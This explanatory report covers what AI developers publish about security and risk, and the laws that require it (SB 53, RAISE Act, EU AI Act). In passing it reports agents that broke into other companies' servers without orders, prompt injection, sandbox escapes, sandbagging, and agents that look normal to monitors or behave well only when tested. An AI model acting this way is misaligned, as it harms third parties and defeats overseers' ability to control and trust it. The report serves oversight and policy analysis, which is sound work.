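# Publishing AI Security Practices: What Risk Assessments and Incident Response Plans Should Contain

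## What do AI companies publish about security, and who reads it?

AI companies publish documents describing how they protect their AI systems, what harm those systems could cause, and how they will respond, or have responded, when something goes wrong. The best known come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments began encouraging companies to publish such documents voluntarily in 2023, and since 2025 a few governments have made parts of them compulsory.

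Organisations choosing an AI model have to rely largely on what its developer writes. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes can run it on sample notes and count the errors. But its staff cannot enter the developer's data centres, read the access logs, see the tests in which the model behaved badly, or find out who is able to copy the model weights (the numbers learned in training; whoever has them can run the model). A ministry choosing a model for its tax office has the same problem. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes a large information gap between those who develop frontier AI and those who oversee or use it, and points to medicine leaflets and nutrition labels as familiar remedies. The comparison is generous, since a regulator approves a medicine's leaflet but no authority approves most of what a developer publishes about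 a model.

### Protecting the system, and protecting the world from it

"Security" here means that a developer has to protect its AI system from attackers and protect the world from the system. Attackers may want to copy the model's weights, read patient notes that the system processes, or plant text that changes how the model behaves. Protecting the world became a bigger job once companies began to run AI agents, because these models use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision and can do damage even when nobody attacks them.

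In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) distinguished cybersecurity incidents from control incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. The agencies define "instructed" broadly. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

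One event can be a control incident for an agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for another company. This happened several times in 2026, when agents broke into other companies' servers without orders. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves money without authorisation and one that operates physical machinery in ways its operator did not allow.

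Misuse fits neither definition neatly. When someone asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, nobody has broken into the system, and the model has followed instructions. Developers treat preventing misuse as part of protecting the world, and they use filters, monitoring and access limits to do it. Securing the weights also helps protect the world, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to remove any remaining safeguards. A hospital may care most about its patient notes, but the theft of weights from its supplier would also endanger the public.

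METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve published company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven contained commitments on securing model weights (Naver's was the exception), and all twelve contained commitments on safeguards for models in use. These counts show whether a framework covers a subject, but not how much the company promises. The frameworks also differ a good deal in what they guard against. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

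NIST may divide its official guidance in the same way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plan grew out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report summarising the workshop.

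### Four kinds of document

A frontier AI framework, which many companies call a safety framework, is a standing document that isn't written for any one model. In it, a developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. For example, in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number, so much still depends on the company's judgement.

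A risk assessment applies such rules to one model. Assessors judge what harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk that remains after safeguards, called residual risk, is acceptable. The UK government advised developers to assess a model, add the safeguards they had promised for that level of risk, and then assess it again, because the safeguards may be too weak. The public mostly sees this work in a system card, a document on one model's tests, risks and safeguards.

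An incident response plan sets out in advance who does what, and when, once someone suspects an incident. Companies write it mainly for their own staff. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 documents on AI risk into a preliminary taxonomy. It places incident response among operational processes, beside testing and access management, and places incident reporting, system documentation and risk disclosure under transparency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a consistent account in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which describes response as real-time work, led by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams, to contain an incident and recover from it.

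An incident report, which often exists in several versions, explains what happened, why, and what the company changed. The Forum uses "incident reporting" only for the formal, one-way notice that a company sends to a government authority when a defined event occurs. People outside government use the term more loosely, to include the account a company posts on its website. The difference matters because a company may have met a duty to notify the government without telling the public anything.

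The documents depend on one another. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to keep any model with strong hacking abilities off the open internet during tests. In the risk assessment of a new model, it then has to measure those abilities and argue that the test environment will contain the model. Its response plan assigns people to stop the agent, preserve the logs and call the affected company if the environment fails. If an agent gets out, investigators can establish for the incident report whether the fault was in the environment, the plan or the estimate of the model's abilities, and the developer can correct the document that was wrong. The US agencies' practices also link incidents to later precautions. According to a lawyer's summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an operator should check before restarting its agents that the strengthened controls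 would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did, and should record the remaining risk it has accepted.

A reader who has all four documents can check them against each other, but the framework alone contains only promises. Few readers get all four, and the table shows roughly who can see which. The table is based on the UK government's 2023 advice, the Forum's brief and the US agencies' practices, and individual companies and laws depart from it.

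| Document | Public | Regulators and other authorities | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Usually the full text | The same text, with more detail on governance and security | Working procedures, named staff |
| Risk assessment of one model | A system card or summary | A fuller version, where a law or an agreement provides for it | Raw test results, methods for drawing out dangerous abilities |
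| Incident response plan | An outline at most | Selected details, such as security measures | The working plan, contact lists, results of drills |
| Incident report | A summary, where the company chooses or a law demands one | A formal notice, and sometimes voluntary detail | Full logs, transcripts, the review after the event |

The other two columns exist mainly because attackers can read anything in the public one. The UK government gave the example of tests for dangerous abilities, where a summary of the results is useful to publish but detailed instructions for bringing out those abilities could do harm. The other reason it accepted for withholding material is commercial secrecy, which is harder for an outsider to check.

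### The readers and their decisions

Regulators read security reports to decide whether to ask questions, open an inquiry or demand a change. The UK government wanted central authorities to receive full versions of what the public sees in summary, and wanted some material, such as the cybersecurity measures around a model, to go directly to security agencies. Authorities also need reports from many companies, since one company's near miss (an event that could easily have become an incident) may be the first sign of a weakness that others share. Acting on reports is harder than receiving them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond. The Forum's members are the companies that would have this duty, but the warning is still valid.

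A customer such as the hospital must decide whether to buy, which tasks to allow, and what protections to add itself. For that it needs a clear statement of the uses the developer considers inappropriate, the model's known failures, and the parts of security the hospital is responsible for. The UK government also wanted deployers, the organisations that use a model or offer it to others without having trained it, to run their own evaluations for their setting. They can do this only if the developer gives them the information the tests require. Public documents may not be enough. Participants in the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The hospital can do little to enforce a promise on a developer's website, and it may have bought the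 model through a reseller or cloud provider.

Independent researchers want to know whether to believe the developer, so they look for details about method, such as how long the evaluators had, whether they could test a version without safeguards, and who paid them. If testers report finding no dangerous ability, the model may lack it or the testers may not have tried hard to find it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included commitments on drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluation, so a researcher reading one of the other five has reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

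Other developers read these publications to learn whether their own systems share a flaw, but much of the information they need is never published. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't name any of them in its brief, so outsiders have to take this on trust.

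The people and companies that an incident harms are in the weakest position. A firm whose server an agent entered did not choose the model and has no contract with its developer. It must quickly decide whether to change its passwords, rebuild its machines or warn its own customers, and a public account three weeks later comes too late to help. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask operators to open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. All of this is voluntary, however. Where no law applies, a victim whose own monitoring missed the intrusion learns of it only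 if the operator notices and chooses to tell them.

### From voluntary promises to law

Publishing on AI security began with promises to governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered both meanings of security. They agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property and to publish transparency reports on what their systems can and cannot do, as the law firm DWT summarised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also agreed to report flaws and risks publicly, including effects on fairness and bias, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*.

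The first company framework followed in September 2023, according to METR, which has a stake in this history because it credits itself with introducing the idea earlier that year. Six companies published safety policies at the UK government's request before the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also published a companion paper on emerging processes, which presented nine processes as options and deliberately did not mandate them.

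The commitments became more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company voluntarily agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the following summit in France. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below those thresholds. Signatories promised public transparency except where disclosure would raise the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share what they withheld from the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Later rules adopted this division between public and confidential disclosure.

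Four more companies joined later. Compliance was partial. Of the 16 original signatories, six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the French summit. METR may define a framework more strictly than those companies would.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. They noted that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and publish it on their websites. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU AI Act commit to defining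 measurable tiers of risk for their models. The US agencies' practices of October 2026 are not legally binding, but the National Law Review's contributor expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The contributor also expects the new definition of a control incident to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

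## What must frontier developers publish before anything goes wrong?

As of December 2026, frontier developers must publish security documents under two sets of rules, even if nothing has gone wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois has delayed its heaviest duties until 2028.

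The three state laws share most of their wording. California's came first, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### Whom California's law covers, and for which risks

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

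The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, reports that lawmakers narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

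The publication duties depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
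- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, losses in share value, and information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

This definition leaves out most of what a hospital would worry about. A leak of patient notes, a wrong summary or a prompt injection that delays a firm's work by a week would normally cause far fewer than 50 casualties and far less than a billion dollars in damage, so a developer can comply with SB 53 without discussing them. An agent that breaks into one company's servers would probably fall below those thresholds too, but the developer may still have to consider whether the same hacking ability could do far more damage elsewhere.

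### What California requires in each document

The framework that a large frontier developer must publish and follow has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
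4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
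9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The company must describe how it secures model weights, but the act doesn't set a required level of protection or name a type of attacker that the practices must withstand. The company must also describe its approach to incidents, but it can keep its working response plan internal. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, including one that weakens the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

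The second public document is a transparency report, due by the day the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

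A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. A model that a company uses only for its own work therefore triggers no public report, however capable it is. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier draft would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models, and the committee's analysis lists the removal of that duty among the concessions to opponents.

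The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The act protects employees who manage these risks from retaliation for reporting violations to the Attorney General. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

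A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to comply with its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The draft had set the maximum at $10 million. For any large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report would pay nothing.

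### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. She wrote in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the whole article with text modelled on California's and removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments.

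Some summaries of the New York law still describe the old version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 100 casualties and a test of $100 million in computing costs. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets the threshold at 50 casualties and has no cost test. Its computing and revenue thresholds match California's.

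New York still goes further than California on a few points. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each of the ten subjects, while California only requires them to describe how they "approach" them. An office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use. The office can also make rules that add reporting or publication duties. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names their contacts and main owners. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file it. Other violations carry a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

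Illinois phases in its requirements under a bill that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and undergo an independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Law firms disagree about when the transparency reports start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed, puts them in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads most provisions as starting in 2027, with the framework and audits starting later.

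The second reading fits the text better. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed one, gives no separate date for the clause on transparency reports, so the act's general date of 1 January 2027 should apply. This is a little odd, because a large developer must then summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. It matters less in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have one. The engrossed version also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make developers easier to compare. The penalties match New York's.

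### The European Union: more for the regulator, less for the public

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models more widely, and its duties include keeping technical documentation that the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) can request and publishing a summary of the training content.

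Article 55 doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework. The more specific commitments are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

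Under that chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out tiers of systemic risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it, and assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate. For each model, it writes a Model Report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months.

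The public gets summaries of both documents, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In California, by contrast, anyone can read the framework, but the Office of Emergency Services has no general right to an unredacted copy and relies on summaries and incident reports. A European customer who wants the fuller public document may do best to read the developer's California framework.

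The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began in August 2026, and that month the Commission sent out information requests on security practices. These requests can cover material that never appears in a public summary, and a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of the same size. The AI Act also requires the Commission to respect confidentiality, so outsiders will see little of the answers unless the Commission acts on them.

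| Law and start date | Document | Public or confidential | Update interval | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Frontier AI framework | Public, with redactions | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| | Transparency report | Public, with redactions | Each new or substantially modified model | Same, large developers only |
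| | Summary of internal-use risk | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | Same |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency report and internal-use summary | As in California | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
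| | Disclosure statement | Filed with the state, which publishes a list of filers | Every two years | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027 | Transparency report and internal-use summary | As in California | As in New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| | Disclosure statement | Filed with the state, which publishes a list of filers | Yearly | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2028 | Framework | Public, with redactions | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
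| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | Framework | Full text to the AI Office; summary to the public where necessary | Yearly assessment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | Model Report | Full text to the AI Office; summary to the public where necessary | Each model; about every six months for the most capable | Same |

The EU can fine companies for breaching the AI Act itself. A company that breaks a promise in the code is not automatically fined, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

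### Describing an approach or meeting a standard

The state laws mostly require a company to describe what it does about catastrophic risk and let it decide how much is enough. According to the Californian committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and a developer only has to explain whether and how it assesses, mitigates and manages the risk.

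There are decent reasons for this choice. Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a narrower one had a better chance of becoming law. The science of testing models is also young. Developers might have outgrown a specific test written into the statute in 2025 within a year or two, while a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk" is open to Hochul's complaint about specificity. Under SB 53, companies must also follow what they publish. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment, but now the state can sue it. Anthropic supported the bill while it was before the legislature, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it even in this form.

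Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, objects to a design that lets companies set their own standard. The state laws do have this problem, because a framework can cover all ten subjects honestly and still have very high danger thresholds and thin safeguards. The Attorney General could sue if the company omitted a subject, lied or broke its word, but not because its thresholds were too high. The laws also discourage specific promises, since each one gives the state something to enforce. A company that writes "we will test every model for six weeks before release" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we will test models appropriately".

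Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote compliance documents in response to the new rules. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI also has a compliance framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework, which has "High" and "Critical" levels.

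Splitting the documents makes it clearer which promises a company regards as legally binding. It may also let the company break its more ambitious promises without penalty by keeping them in the voluntary policy. How far that works is uncertain, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might treat the voluntary policy as part of the framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them. Customers should check which of the two documents a salesperson is quoting.

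The EU's approach falls between the two designs. Companies that sign the code still choose their own risk tiers, but Article 55 requires them to mitigate systemic risk and have adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission can decide that their measures fall short. The word "adequate" will remain vague until the Commission or a court applies it to a company.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the 2026 amendment, has proposed minimum standards for large developers' frameworks in New York. Another State Senate bill of his, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the state office to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 that set those standards.

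### What Congress could change

No comprehensive federal law governs AI development, as lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed. The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation by other means. A December 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. None of these measures is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress has not passed a law that does so.

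Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing further duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That could block a New York standard of the kind Gounardes wants. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which the federal law would instead set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

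The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, but states may still move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He told a panel in Washington on 1 December that even a three-year federal block on state rules would be too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

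## What should a published risk assessment contain?

A published risk assessment should let an outsider follow a developer's reasoning for using or releasing a particular model. The state laws leave most of the content to the companies. The EU code of practice is more specific about what belongs in a Model Report, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out those requirements as a template that a company can copy and fill in. METR added items from SB 53 and its own comparison of company frameworks, and marked the source of each part.

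In the November 2025 version of the template, METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that meets every item has probably done only the minimum. The Code's list is for a report to the AI Office, but customers and researchers need answers to the same questions, so it is also a fair test of a public document.

### The model and the ways it could do harm

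The assessment should begin by identifying the system. Under the Code, a company describes how it built the model, how the model differs from its other models, which versions it will sell or use, and how the safeguards and risks of those versions differ. METR adds to this list the basic facts that SB 53 requires in a transparency report.

A risk assessment should state which version of a system produced each result, because one product name often covers several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards applied in production, and tests of a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Both tests are sensible, but a hospital that buys Opus 5.5 gets neither version. Its version sits behind filters, and Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Exame's *Anthropic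 lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). If the assessment doesn't identify the version tested, readers may credit the model with good behaviour that came from the filters.

A risk assessment should also state the cut-off date for its evidence, because without it readers can't tell whether the assessors knew about the latest incident or model. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had focused on the evidence available up to 20 August, when it finished the draft for its reviewers.

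The assessment should next describe specific harm scenarios, including who does what with the model and how the harm follows. A heading such as "cyber risk" isn't enough. For example, a criminal with basic skills might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and lock its records. The relevant test depends on who or what causes the harm. Measuring how much a model helps a novice reveals little about the risk from a state laboratory, or from an AI agent that acts without being asked.

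Under the Code, companies always analyse four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They add others depending on what the model can do and how far the harm could spread. In METR's template, the company records why it included or excluded each risk. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the company examined an excluded risk and found it small or never examined it.

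METR gives a good example of a stated exclusion. Its sample danger level for weapons leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. Giving these reasons lets readers who disagree dispute them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three catastrophic threats. A LessWrong post about the report, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks and manipulation, which the Code always includes, aren't separate threats in that list. Anthropic's system cards cover tests for cyber abilities and covert influence campaigns, so readers need both the report and the system cards for the full assessment.

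### The evidence, and what 40 clean trials prove

For each scenario, a risk assessment should describe what the testers did. The Code's list covers how they ran each evaluation, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers, how the scores compare with human scores where relevant, and how they drew out the model's abilities. METR's template is demanding on this last point. Testers should train the model further on the task, use versions that don't refuse requests, and let agents work until they stop improving or cost as much as a skilled human. They should also check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

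The Code also calls for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples should be random because a company that picks its own examples can choose the most flattering ones. Even five transcripts might show that the model failed because a tool crashed, or that it refused and the scoring software counted the refusal as inability. The public can't see samples from weapons tests, but a company could publish samples from harmless tests and send the rest to the regulator.

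The number of trials matters. Suppose a developer runs 40 trials to find out whether its new agent will break out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for hacking exercises. The agent stays inside every time, and the developer writes, "No escapes were observed."

The statement is true, but it would also be true after four trials or 4,000. If the trials are independent and the agent has the same chance p of escaping in each, the chance of seeing no escapes in 40 trials is (1 − p)^40. An agent that escapes in 5% of runs would therefore pass the test about 13% of the time.

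To find the one-sided 95% upper bound, the developer looks for the escape rate at which 40 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The developer can therefore rule out escape rates above about 7.2% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be that high, which would mean about 72 escapes in 1,000 runs. It would need 299 trials without an escape to get the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

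The bound depends heavily on whether the results are independent. If a developer runs eight exercises five times each and the agent handles an exercise the same way every time, there are only eight independent results, and the same formula gives a bound of about 31%.

A better published statement would be: "We ran 40 different six-hour hacking exercises in the sandbox that our staff use, with refusal training removed and no live monitor. The agent never reached an outside address. Under these conditions, and treating the exercises as independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the escape rate is 7.2%." This is less reassuring than "no escapes were observed", but it gives readers enough detail to ask why the developer stopped at 40, or whether staff ever give the agent more than six hours. The phrase "under these conditions" matters because the calculation doesn't cover an agent that behaves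 well only when it suspects a test.

A similar problem came up in Congress after Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But if only 3,000 of the runs had given an agent any route to the internet (another invented figure), the relevant rate would be one in 1,000.

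### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Readers also need to know how well the safeguards work and where they operate. METR's sample measures for a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons include identity checks, monitoring and output filters. Before release, the company must also verify that thousands of hours of attempts can't find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general. The number of hours matters because "we found no universal jailbreak", like "no escapes were observed", is weak evidence if the reader doesn't know how long anyone looked.

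An assessment should state which traffic each safeguard covers and how the company checks that the safeguard is running. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on chats with its contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. Most press coverage passed over the disclosure, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to it. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, but a reader who had seen only the filters' test results would have overestimated the protection for eleven months.

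For residual risk, the Code requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers fully draw out the model's abilities. Without both figures, an outsider can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind good filters. The two need different precautions because the dangerous model becomes much riskier if a filter fails.

In the invented sandbox example, the developer might add a monitor that stops nine out of ten escapes. Multiplying 7.2% by one tenth gives about 0.7%, or seven escapes in 1,000 runs. That is right only if the monitor misses escapes at random. An agent skilful enough to escape may also be good at looking normal, in which case the monitor would miss more than one in ten. The developer should either explain why it thinks it can multiply the two figures or not multiply them.

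Companies usually describe catastrophic risks in words. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These ratings show the direction of change, but one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million.

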